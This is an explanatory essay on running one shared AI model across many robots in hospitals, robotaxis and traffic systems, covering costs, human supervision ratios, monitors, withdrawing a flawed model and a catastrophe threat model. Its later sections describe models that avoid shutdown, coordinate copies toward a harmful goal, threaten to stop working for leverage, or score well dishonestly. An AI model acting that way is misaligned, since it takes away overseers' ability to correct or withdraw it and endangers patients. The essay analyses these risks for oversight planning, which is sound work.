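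Local control keeps a robot safe when its connection drops, but designers have to consider what happens if every robot uses the same fallback at once. Stopping is reasonable for one robotaxi on a quiet street. In San Francisco the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns of hundreds of frozen robotaxis during an earthquake, flood or fire. A nurse robot might do better to finish lowering the patient and move out of the doorway before stopping.

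The last protection is people who can still do the work. NATS estimated that about 200 extra staff could replace 80% of its automatic flight-plan processing during the busiest seven months of the year, for £10.75 million a year. They would pay for themselves if they prevented the whole loss from a failure like the one in 2023 once every seven to nine years. But they couldn't have prevented all of the 2023 loss, and NATS expected that so much manual entry would introduce dangerous errors. The Civil Aviation Authority's review panel agreed that full manual backup was not worth the cost. Airlines bore about £65 million of the loss, so NATS would also have been paying largely to protect other companies.

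Equipment is of little use to staff who haven't practised with it. NATS had data-entry terminals at its Prestwick centre too, but the staff there had no training in entering complete flight plans. A hospital would need to give its nurses regular turns at the robots' work, and accept that those shifts might be slower. During the 2023 failure, NATS used its limited manual capacity mainly for aircraft already in the air and kept others on the ground. A hospital could likewise keep enough trained people to replace the four robots that work directly with patients, and let the fetching and tidying wait.

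### The case for one well-tested model

A repair to a shared model also benefits everything that runs on it. After the San Francisco power cut, Waymo began sending all its cars an update that gives them information about regional outages. Teaching hundreds of human drivers to handle unlit traffic lights better would take much longer, and some would forget. NATS added a filter to keep the same combination of waypoints from stopping its software again.

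Dividing a fleet among several models also leaves less evidence about each one. If a single model performs 3,000 operations without error, that can show its error rate is below one in 1,000. If three models each performed 1,000 of those operations, the same level of confidence would only be enough to show that each model's error rate is below one in 333.

Suppose, pessimistically, that each of the three models fails three times as often as a single shared model would. With a single model and a shared trigger, the whole fleet of 10,000 robots would stop about once in 27 years. With three models, a third of the fleet would stop about once every three years. The average number of failures would triple, and 3,333 stopped robots would still be far too many for a backup team of six. Three models would help mainly if every hospital used a mixture of them, so that the remaining robots could take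 over the most urgent work. If each hospital used only one model, a failure would still stop all the robots in some hospitals, and this would happen more often.

The case for a single model is therefore good where failures are frequent, mild and easy to repair. It is weaker for surgery or nursing, where a fault can kill patients before the repair arrives. The channel used to repair every robot at once can also deliver a faulty update that breaks them all, as CrowdStrike's did to computers. An operator can reduce this risk and keep most of the speed of repair by sending even urgent updates to a few robots in each role an hour before the rest. An hour would have been long enough to detect CrowdStrike's fault, because the file crashed computers when they loaded it.

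## What it would take to replace human workers

A hospital that keeps trained nurses in reserve in case its robots stop working has to pay for both, so the robots have to cost a good deal less than the people they replace. Their main economic advantage is that a developer can copy a skill once a model has learned it. Every nurse needs years of training, but a company can put the weights of one good nursing model in any number of robots.

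### Paying for training once

If a model costs F to train and test, and N robots each use it for T hours, training adds this much to each hour of work:

F / (N · T)

Suppose a nursing model costs $100 million to train and each robot works for 12,000 hours before it wears out. Training then adds $83 to the cost of each robot's hour of work in a fleet of 100 robots, 83 cents in a fleet of 10,000, and less than a cent in a fleet of a million. Each robot can run its own copy of the model, unconnected to the others, and the saving is the same.

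In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considers how copying AI workers could change companies. A firm could copy its best engineer, or a whole team that works well together, and train the copies very deeply because the cost would be spread across thousands of them. Copies of one manager could replace all the middle managers, and a central AI could absorb what every copy learned. Firms would probably grow much larger, because exact copies could coordinate more easily than people do. They would still need profits and losses to judge whether their plans were good. Patel assumes AI that can do almost anything a person can, and is only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

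Patel's essay combines two meanings of "one system". Copying an AI engineer takes only identical weights, but a central AI that learns from all its copies needs shared memory or constant retraining, which is much harder. Patel also expects the cost of a role to fall to the cost of its computing, so that another copy of a top engineer would cost pennies. That can't be true of nursing on a ward, because each additional AI nurse needs a robot.

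### The cost of a useful hour

A rough formula for a physical job is

cost per useful hour = (H/T + c + w/n) / s

H is the price of the robot, T the hours it works before it wears out, and c the cost of computing per hour. A supervisor earns w an hour and looks after n robots, and s is the robot's speed compared with a person's.

A $40,000 robot that lasts 12,000 hours costs $3.33 an hour. Dream Labs advertises Dream-1, its model for two-armed robots, from $3 an hour. A supervisor who earns $40 an hour and looks after eight robots adds $5 an hour for each. The total is $11.33 an hour if the robot works at human speed. At half that speed, the robot needs two hours to do what a person does in one, so the same work costs $22.67.

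| Change to the example | Cost per useful hour |
|---|---|
| None | $11.33 |
| The robot is free | $8.00 |
| Computing is free | $8.33 |
| The supervisor looks after four robots | $16.33 |
| The robot lasts 3,000 hours | $21.33 |
| The robot works at half human speed | $22.67 |
| Each robot has its own supervisor | $46.33 |

Speed and supervision affect the cost of using a robot most. Halving the robot's speed doubles the whole cost, while getting the robot for free would save only $3.33. A robot with its own supervisor costs more than paying the supervisor to do the job.

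The number of robots one person can supervise depends on how often the robots fail. The Robot Report's *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (2026) gives an average success rate of 99% on six tasks, including packing a phone into a case in 15.5 seconds. At that speed and success rate, a robot would pack about 232 phones an hour and fail about 2.3 times. If each failure takes a person three minutes to deal with, each robot would need seven minutes of help an hour, so one supervisor could manage eight robots without a break. At 90% reliability, each robot would need 70 minutes of help an hour, more than one person can give. At 99.9%, one supervisor could manage 86 robots. Generalist AI acknowledges that some tasks need a success rate above 99%.

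*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly argues that the main limit on growth across the whole economy is the cost of having people check the machines' work.

### Real prices

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, is more optimistic. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock could pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced a worker who costs $30 an hour. This calculation leaves out the cost of computing and supervision, and assumes the robot works as fast as a person. At half that speed, it would do $15 of work an hour. After $3 for computing and $5 for supervision, with one supervisor for every eight robots, it would save $7 an hour and take about six months to pay for itself. With one supervisor for every four robots, it would save only $2 an hour and wear out before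 it had paid for itself. But Binder assumes an AI that can do all the thinking people do at work, and such an AI might need very little supervision.

Hardware is already cheaper than in the $40,000 example. Binder puts the price of Unitree's child-sized G1 at about $13,500 and reports that Tesla is aiming for $20,000 for its full-size Optimus. AgiBot, the largest maker of humanoids, shipped 9,700 humanoids and had revenue of almost $300 million in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That is at most about $31,000 per robot. Dream Labs puts a basic pair of arms at $2,000. With a G1, the example's total falls to $9.13, but a child-sized robot couldn't lift most patients. The 12,000-hour lifetime is less certain than the price, since few humanoids have done steady work for that long.

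The price of computing varies more. The 52-robot hospital needed 19 chips, so if a chip rents for $3 an hour, computing costs about $1.10 an hour per robot. The robot using GPT-6 Astra took four hours to put a pen in a holder, a job that takes a person a few seconds. That cost $55, or almost $14 an hour.

There is little good evidence on speed. GEN-1 assembles a box in 12.1 seconds, compared with about 34 for two earlier models, but this isn't a comparison with a person. Dream Labs plays its clips of real robots at four or eight times normal speed, which suggests that the robots are slow but doesn't show how slow. At a quarter of human speed, the example's cost would be $45.33 an hour.

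### Four jobs, four different savings

That is almost exactly what an American nurse earns. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts median pay in May 2024 at $93,600 a year for registered nurses, $144,580 for air traffic controllers and at least $239,200 for physicians and surgeons. The table converts these to hourly rates and leaves out pensions and other employment costs.

| Role | What another AI worker needs | American pay per hour |
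|---|---|---|
| Game character | Computing | Usually none, since most characters are already software |
| Nurse | A robot at the bedside, computing, supervision | About $45 |
| Surgeon | An operating robot and, for now, a surgeon beside it | At least $115 |
| Air traffic controller | Computing and a link to radar and radio | About $70 |

Patel's argument applies best to game characters because they need no hardware beyond the player's computer and a server. The AI would mostly replace simple scripts, though it may also take work from writers and voice actors.

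Air traffic control would need few instances of an AI system. The United States has about 24,000 controllers, who together earn roughly $3.5 billion a year, while its 3.4 million registered nurses earn about $320 billion. A developer that replaced every controller would have to spread the cost of training and certification over a small market.

A surgical robot saves no labour if a surgeon has to watch it throughout the operation, because supervision alone then costs the surgeon's full wage. The robot could still be worth buying if it operated better or faster, but it would cut staff costs only if one surgeon could safely supervise several operations at once.

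Nursing offers the largest saving but also needs the most hardware. Covering one position day and night takes more than four people working 40 hours a week, and one robot could cover most of those hours if it worked at human speed. But it would have to do the whole job, and the most proven ward robots only make deliveries.

Many of these jobs are already unfilled. The World Health Organization estimated a worldwide shortage of 5.8 million nurses in 2023, and in 2025 the FAA had about 3,000 fewer controllers than it wanted. The Association of American Medical Colleges expects the United States to be short of between 10,100 and 19,900 surgeons by 2036. When a hospital can't fill a job, the alternative to a robot is overtime or no care at all, so even a slow robot may be worth buying.

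### How quickly factories could supply the bodies

Copying an AI system's weights takes minutes, but factories have to build each robot. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that factories made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, along with 81,000 four-legged robots, 570,000 robot arms and 33 million wheeled robots, most of them vacuum cleaners. Humanoid production had been doubling every six months.

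Humanoid robot shipments are still growing fast. Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports that more than 38,000 humanoids were shipped in the first nine months of 2026, based on figures from the market analysts Counterpoint Research. Few do ordinary jobs. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* reports that more than 60% of those shipped in the first half of the year were for entertainment, research or producing training data. Another 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to logistics.

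The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world's current output of reducers could supply about 500,000 humanoids a year if no other industry used any. A new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. If demand jumped at the end of 2027, they think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million.

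Replacing the world's roughly 30 million nurses would take most of that. A nurse works perhaps 1,800 hours a year, so a robot that lasts 12,000 hours and works at human speed does 6.7 nurse-years of work before it wears out. The world would need 4.5 million new robots every year just for nursing, or 9 million if they worked at half speed. People would also want humanoids for warehouses, factories and homes. This gives operators a reason to use cheaper bodies where they can, such as wheeled robots for deliveries and fixed arms for preparing medicines.

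### The tasks that machines can't do yet

Suppose AI surgeons let a hospital do twice as many operations, but the number of nurses on the wards stays the same. The hospital can't treat twice as many patients, because nobody would be available to look after the extra ones. Economists call tasks like surgery and nursing complements, and the scarce ones weak links.

The same limit applies within a nurse's day. Keeping records and talking with colleagues took up about 18% of the Italian nurses' time. If AI did all of this work, the nurses could do at most 1/(1 − 0.18) = 1.22 times as much of everything else.

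The economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply this idea to the American economy. They suppose that machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of GDP, while the amount of other work stays the same. Output is then multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At σ = 0, tasks can't replace one another at all, and below 1 every task is essential. At σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use, output would rise by only 18% if machines did the tasks that make up a third of GDP with infinite productivity. But at 0.5 the gain would be 50%, and at 0.75 output would more than triple.

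They also simulate an economy in which automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, yearly growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If every machine improves as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and incomes become infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. Staying overnight with a confused dementia patient is one of their examples of a job people will probably keep for decades.

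The results of these models depend heavily on whether such jobs last forever. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that people can stay necessary if an essential physical task takes a very large amount of computing to automate and computing is limited. If computing is unlimited, people stay necessary only if at least one such task is impossible to automate. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) predicts full automation in the long run even when tasks are complements, provided that more data keeps making machines better at every task.

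### Replies from people who expect rapid growth

Some critics think the weak links won't last long enough to matter. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts that robots will do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and that growth will reach at least 30% by 2040. Energy would then be a more likely bottleneck than labour. The argument depends on AI's rapid progress on mental tasks carrying over to physical ones. Many of the robot results support this for short tasks, but none covers a whole nursing shift.

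In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) criticises the model for assuming that new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, when companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks because that would be the most profitable. The model also has no separate stock of digital workers that investment could increase. Coey accepts that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

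Binder answers that workers can switch tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone else could move to the remaining task. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives only a 3.6-fold increase in that case at σ = 0.3, because it holds the amount of human work on the remaining task fixed. Binder's figure assumes that the workers who switch can do the remaining task. A hospital porter can retrain fairly quickly to sit with dementia patients, but not to remove a gallbladder.

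Binder also argues that physical production doesn't need doctors or babysitters to grow. Using American data on what 402 industries buy from one another, he calculates that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year, or in less than two years if construction delays are included. Starting from today's factories, the first doubling would take several years. *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that robot factories could copy themselves about once a year, after a first stage in which AI directs human workers and raises physical output tenfold. If Binder is right, robot production could boom while people still did most of the nursing.

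### The pace of organisations

Even if a robot is good and cheap, a hospital still has to fit it into the way it works. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that the speed of its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They see the next step as finding out whether drug testing can safely be made faster.

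If a delivery robot saves each of ten nurses on a shift 10% of their time, the hospital gains one nurse's worth of work, but in hundreds of scattered minutes. The hospital can remove a post only by reorganising the other nine jobs. Otherwise, the nurses spend the time on patients or take a proper break, which may be a better use of it. The hospital also needs approvals and liability arrangements for each new use of the robot.

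Binder thinks such delays will last a few years at most, which is small compared with the uncertainty about when human-level AI will arrive. A region that kept the robots out would end up poorer than its neighbours. This argument is more convincing for factories, which can move, than for hospitals, which have to be near their patients.

Dream Labs expects robots to spread first among consumers and small teams, because a large organisation won't buy one that doesn't beat a person on cost, speed or reliability. More than 10,000 people bought Hugging Face's $399 Microduck within four days of its launch, mainly because it was cute. Sales like these could make robots cheaper and produce training data, but data from a toy walking around a kitchen would do little to help a robot learn nursing.

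### Who gains

Suppose a nurse costs $45 an hour and a robot costs $22.67 for the same work. The robot's supplier and the hospital can divide the $22.33 difference. If several suppliers compete, the price should fall towards $22.67, and patients or taxpayers may get most of the benefit. A supplier with no competitors could charge almost $45.

Copying favours large suppliers because they can spread the cost of training over more robots. In the earlier example, a company with a million robots paid less than a cent an hour for training, while one with 100 paid $83. A model that does many jobs spreads that cost over even more hours, and its owner can use profits from one occupation to undercut specialists in another. Patel expects firms to protect themselves with data from their industry once they can no longer do so by hiring the best people. Hospitals would also find it hard to switch suppliers,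 since a new model would need new approvals and retrained staff. Models with downloadable weights, such as π0.5 and GR00T, limit what a supplier can charge, but only if they are good enough for the job.

The manufacture of robot bodies is concentrated too. Counterpoint Research attributes 86% of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 to five companies, and TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) puts nearly all of the market in China. A European hospital might therefore depend on an American company for its robots' model weights and a Chinese one for their bodies.

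How workers fare depends heavily on whether some jobs still need people. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, machine owners' share of income rises to 100% if machines can do everything. If people must always do some essential tasks, that share eventually falls towards zero, because human work is the only thing still scarce. Nurses could do very well in the second case, at least until people who had lost other jobs trained as nurses and competed with them.

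A general model makes changing jobs harder. When machines replaced telephone operators, many could find other office work. If one model learns nursing, warehouse work and cleaning at about the same time, people who lose one of these jobs have fewer alternatives. Those still employed have less power to bargain for better pay, because robots can keep a ward running during a strike. Binder extends this argument to governments, which have historically needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers. A state that no longer needed its citizens could ignore them, as some rulers of oil-rich states already can.

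Workers can also lose skills while they still have their jobs. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they started using AI, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. Other changes could explain some of the drop, but it is consistent with lack of practice.

New workers may never learn the skills. Surgeons usually learn on routine operations, which a robot is likely to take over first. A hospital can keep some routine operations for trainees, but it then pays for a surgeon and a trainee to do work that a robot could do more cheaply. If trainees can move to another hospital once they qualify, each hospital has a reason to let others pay for the training.

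## Human oversight and the risk of losing control

A hospital that stops training surgeons and nurses also loses the people who could tell when a robot is making a mistake. The remaining staff can supervise only a limited number of robots, depending on how often each one needs help and how long that help takes.

### How many robots one person can supervise

If a robot works for an average time A between requests for help, and a person needs an average time I to deal with each request, the most robots that person can serve is

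N = A / I

*FleetScape* (2026) applies this formula to drones that inspect buildings. It estimates that each drone needs a person's help about every 263 seconds, for example to change its route or to steer it by hand when it loses its satellite signal. The average request takes 24.8 seconds, including the time to understand the situation, so one operator can manage about ten drones. This is an upper limit because the calculation gives the operator no breaks and assumes that two drones never need help at the same time.

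*Reverse to Advance* (2026) makes a similar estimate for robot arms practising four different tasks. Ten arms would use between 8.5% and 30.8% of one person's time on average, depending on the task. But several arms might need help at once, so waits can be long even when the average looks manageable. In the earlier cost example, one supervisor looked after eight packing robots that each failed about 2.3 times an hour and took three minutes to fix. If the failures come at random and some take much longer to fix than others, a robot waits about four minutes on average before anyone starts to help it. That delay is acceptable when a robot is putting a phone in its case, but not when a patient is halfway out of bed.

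Robotaxi companies have much higher ratios. In February 2026, about 70 people were on duty at any time to help a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). They respond to the cars' requests for advice, such as how to get around an obstacle, rather than watching the cars. Someone usually answers within seconds, and the car can reject the advice. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of these requests before anyone answers.

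Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo's cars were providing about 400,000 rides a week, so the staff can't have spent more than 106 seconds per ride on average. The true figure may be far lower, but outsiders can't check it. All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned refused to say how often their vehicles need help, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Markey has asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Staff time per ride may also have changed since February, because Waymo's service had grown from six cities to 13 metropolitan areas by September, according to *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026).

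One person can help 43 cars partly because a vehicle can usually stop somewhere safe, whereas a robot holding a patient upright has no equivalent option. If nobody answers one of Aurora's driverless trucks, it makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the motorway, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026).

Even with a good ratio of human supervisors to machines, oversight can fail when many machines need help at once. This happened to Waymo during the San Francisco power cut, although its cars still crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the disruption looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

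Human help can also be wrong. Markey's office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. The car acted on that information, although the companies say their vehicles ignore dangerous advice.

Watching robots continuously is harder than answering their questions. *GURU* (2026) describes field trials by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which one person was able to supervise 100 robots of different kinds, but the supervisor's measured workload repeatedly passed the threshold for overload. American rules allow one person to fly only one small civilian drone at a time without a waiver.

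### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Lisanne Bainbridge, quoted in *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision*, observed in 1983 that automation leaves operators two kinds of task, monitoring the machine and taking over from it. Better automation makes both harder. An operator who hasn't seen a fault for months is less likely to notice the next one, which *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* calls the automation conundrum. A meta-analysis described in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* found that as machines took over more of a task, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people did worse when the machine failed and they had to take over.

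In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026), 12 volunteers monitored a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes and judged its decisions. They reacted more slowly after longer waits, although no wait lasted more than 92 seconds. The experiment was small, but a nurse supervising a reliable robot might wait weeks before needing to intervene.

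People also miss rare things more often than common ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls when only one display in ten contained a T. The students found more Ts when the researchers added displays known to contain one and gave feedback afterwards. Airports similarly project fake weapons into X-ray images of bags. A hospital could show its supervisors recordings of bad lifts, but this might not help them notice a wrong dose, because the benefit in the experiments was largely limited to targets that resembled those in the added displays.

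Asking a person to approve every action isn't a solution either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding tool approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably safe, but Anthropic also tested people on dangerous ones. Hyrax, a company blog, reports that people stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automated classifier stopped 89%. People's rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

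If a person also reviewed every command the classifier allowed, and the two made their mistakes independently, the share of dangerous commands missed would fall only from 11% to 9.5%. But the tool's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, so they seem to read plans much more carefully than single commands. A ward might therefore do better to have a nurse approve a robot's plan for each patient rather than fifty separate movements.

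### Controls that don't depend on constant attention

| Control | Example in a hospital | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on each instance | A delivery robot's session has no access to the medicine cabinet or the city's signals | Staff widen the limits for convenience, or the harm is possible within them |
| Local emergency stop | A button cuts power to the robot's arm without using the network | Nobody is near the button, or stopping is itself dangerous |
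| Automated monitoring | A separate program checks each action and pauses suspicious ones | It makes the same mistakes as the model, or raises so many alarms that staff ignore them |
| Staged permissions | A robot lifts patients with a nurse present before it may lift them alone | A good record at an easy task is weak evidence about a harder one |
| Withdrawal | The operator removes the model from every robot | Nobody else can do the work |

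Limits and emergency stops are the most dependable safeguards because they work whatever the model's goals are. An instance without a password for the traffic system can't change a signal, even if it reasons badly, and a force limit in a robot's arm applies to every command. A monitor is less dependable if it runs the same weights as the robot, because it may misread a scene in the same way.

Planners can also do some of the safety work themselves. Google DeepMind tests Gemini Robotics ER 2 for this with a new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic. According to Parada, it measures whether the planner refuses unsafe calls to the model that moves the robot, can predict that a task is impossible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. In separate tests, Hansen and Xu found that ER 2 stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear. They report significant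 gains over the previous version in detecting people and following safety instructions.

The planner may score better than the previous version and still not be good enough for a hospital. If a robot passes people 300 times in a shift and stops correctly 99% of the time, it still fails three times. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that stopping for people is part of the company's research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A ward robot would therefore need a separate certified sensor that can stop it without the planner.

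Requests for help also take up supervisors' time. If each of the hospital's 52 robots sends one question an hour and each answer takes two minutes, answering them all requires 1.7 people working full time. At four questions an hour, it would require seven. Making a planner more cautious therefore increases the number of supervisors needed, which gives a short-staffed hospital a reason to prefer a planner that requests help less often.

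A model that refuses a harmful request in conversation may still carry it out when controlling a robot. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports a simulated test in which seven leading models refused 73% of harmful robot instructions that arrived as ordinary text requests, 25% when they wrote programs to control the robot, and only 18–19% when they commanded its gripper or joints directly. A hospital therefore can't rely on a safety test in which a model only answers questions. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) compares the two more fairly for household hazards by having models judge whether an instruction is risky and, separately, control a robot given the same instruction.

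### Withdrawing a model that is already at work

Suppose a developer discovers that its model, which runs hospital wards and traffic signals, sometimes misses a patient's allergy. The developer could withdraw the model from every robot and junction at once, or leave it running while engineers prepare a fix.

It is easy to stop using the model for traffic signals. Each junction goes back to its stored timetable, and the worst result is probably slow traffic that morning. But the flaw doesn't concern traffic, so the city might let the model keep controlling the signals until the extra nurses have driven to work.

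The wards are harder. Let p be the rate of serious injuries if the flawed model carries on, q the rate if nobody does the robots' work, and m the share of that work that staff can take over immediately. Stopping is safer when

p > q(1 − m)

Suppose the flaw would cause 5 serious injuries in every 1,000 hours, and leaving all the robots' work undone would cause 100.

| Share of the work that staff can take over | Injuries per 1,000 hours if the robots stop | Injuries per 1,000 hours if they continue | Safer choice |
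|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 2 | 5 | Stop |
| 80% | 20 | 5 | Continue |
| 30% | 70 | 5 | Continue |

These invented numbers illustrate how dependence on a model makes it harder to switch off safely. In the bottom row, the switch still works, but using it would do more harm than leaving the flawed model running. The flaw would have to be 14 times as dangerous for stopping to be safer. A hospital can become more dependent without anyone deciding that it should, as nurses retire and managers hire fewer replacements because the robots work well.

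The developer also wouldn't have these figures at 3 a.m. The flaw might affect only allergies, or it might be the first sign of something much worse. A sensible threshold is hard to set during an emergency, so the hospital and the developer should agree beforehand on who can order a withdrawal and what evidence is enough. To protect itself from lawsuits, the developer may withdraw the system too quickly, leaving the hospital to deal with the effects on the ward.

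The hospital has options between stopping every robot and changing nothing. It could stop the robots from giving medicines but let them fetch and clean. It could call in staff and withdraw the robots one ward at a time, or go back to an older version of the weights. The older version helps only if it doesn't have the same flaw, still works with the current robots and still has approval. Any robot that is lifting someone has to lower them before it stops.

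A hospital can switch off its robots for an hour on a planned day, with extra staff standing by, to find out how much of the robots' work its staff could take over. Regulators need this information too. A regulator's threat to shut down a dangerous model isn't very convincing if the shutdown would also close a city's wards, and the developer then has less reason to obey the regulator.

### The argument for a catastrophe

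The allergy flaw is an accident, and the model does nothing to prevent its own withdrawal. Some researchers worry about a model that would try to prevent it. The argument that a model with many embodied jobs could cause a catastrophe depends on four claims all being true: its instances share a harmful goal, they can act together, their jobs give them enough physical power, and people notice too late or can't withdraw the model.

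Each claim's probability has to take account of the ones before it:

P(catastrophe) = P(goal) · P(together | goal) · P(power | goal, together) · P(too late | all three)

These four probabilities are not independent, because a model with a harmful goal would have a reason to coordinate its copies and to hide what it was doing. It would therefore be a mistake to estimate them separately, at say 10%, 50%, 20% and 50%, and multiply them to get 0.5%.

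The best reason to think copies could share a harmful goal is that training has already produced broad misbehaviour nobody intended, and identical weights would carry it into every job. Steve Omohundro argued more generally in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that many different goals would give a system a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't achieve them afterwards. However, the misbehaviour developers have seen in real work has mostly been pursuing an assigned task recklessly or finding a dishonest way to score well. A copy that pursues only its own task shares no plan with the others and may get in their way.

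Copies of a model can work together, since 1,000 of them wrote a proof in just over a day. But teams of copies in a simulated clinic often failed to get an urgent patient an appointment, and a hospital and a city can keep their networks separate. I expect this objection to weaken because models are getting better at teamwork and operators will connect jobs whenever that is useful.

A model that runs essential services could do great damage by refusing to work, and the threat alone might be enough for it to get its way. But robots are still few and depend on people to charge and repair them, and force limits and safeguards in traffic signal cabinets block some of the worst actions. A model capable of causing a catastrophe could probably also do more harm through computer networks than through nurse robots. Robots would matter most if there were enough of them to run power stations and chip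 factories without people, because the model would then no longer need human workers, but current production is far below that level.

People are bad at watching reliable machines, so they might notice a model's misbehaviour too late. However, physical misbehaviour is hard to hide. A plan would have to stay secret on thousands of wards, and one copy that acted too early could alert everyone. Nurses could also use the emergency stops without asking the developer. But an early warning helps only if operators can act on it, and the dependence in the withdrawal example might prevent that. A hospital whose staff can cover only 30% of the work might have to keep using a model it no longer trusts.

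The claim about physical power is the weakest of the four for today's robots. Dependence deserves attention earlier because it can grow for years while everything is going well, and it would also make an ordinary flaw more dangerous.

### Bounded services, or one model that everyone can examine

Eric Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people can have very capable AI without building a single agent that pursues long-term goals. In his view, AI can instead consist of many services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. For example, a lifting service would receive a patient's weight and position, move the patient to a chair and then stop. Another service would time the traffic lights at a junction for the next five minutes. Neither would have the information or the time to carry out a long plan, which weakens the claims about shared goals and acting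 together.

Gwern Branwen had already made the main case against relying on such limits in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Systems that choose their own actions tend to be more useful than systems that only answer questions, so competition pushes developers towards agents. A hospital that found bounded services inconvenient might also connect them with a planner that has a permanent memory, which would bring back much of what the design had removed. The two ambulances in the earlier example, though, needed only a short session.

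Specialists could also examine a single shared model more thoroughly. Twelve outside specialists could spend a year working on it together, instead of each examining a different model alone. Some makers of small, narrow models might never let anyone examine them. As with ordinary faults, the developer could correct every copy of the shared model, but anything the specialists missed would be in every copy too. Examining the weights also doesn't reveal what a particular hospital has added, such as its instructions, its shared memory and the equipment it lets the robots use.

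The two views are compatible, because Drexler's services don't need separate weights. Every service could be a short session of one well-examined model, with access only to the equipment for its own task. This would reduce the danger from hidden goals and from coordination, but every service would still share any serious flaw in the model, and operators would have to either stop them all or keep running them with the flaw.

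### Approving a model or approving each use

The EU AI Act regulates both general models and particular uses of AI. Makers of the most capable general models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but they don't need approval before release. Stricter rules apply to high-risk uses, which include many medical devices and road traffic management. The maker must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of the risk of trusting it too much, override it and stop it in a safe state. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The Act doesn't say how many robots one person may oversee.

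These oversight duties will take effect in December 2027 for uses such as road traffic and in August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, under changes that EU legislators agreed in 2026. Air traffic control comes mainly under aviation law, and a game character would not usually count as high-risk.

The Act also covers general systems used in ways the maker didn't intend. Google DeepMind forbids using ER 2 in healthcare and transportation. If a hospital used it for high-risk nursing work anyway, the hospital could take on a maker's legal duties and would have to show that the system met the Act's requirements.

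Three proposals in the US Congress, none of which is law, focus on the model: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

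A regulator that can block a model before release doesn't face the withdrawal problem, because no hospital depends on the model yet. But nobody can yet test the model in all the jobs it will do. A regulator that approves each use can test the lifting robot on a real ward, but may not find out that the same model also runs the city's traffic signals and half the country's other hospitals. Someone would have to keep a register of which essential services depend on which model. The regulator could then limit the share of those services that depends on any one model.

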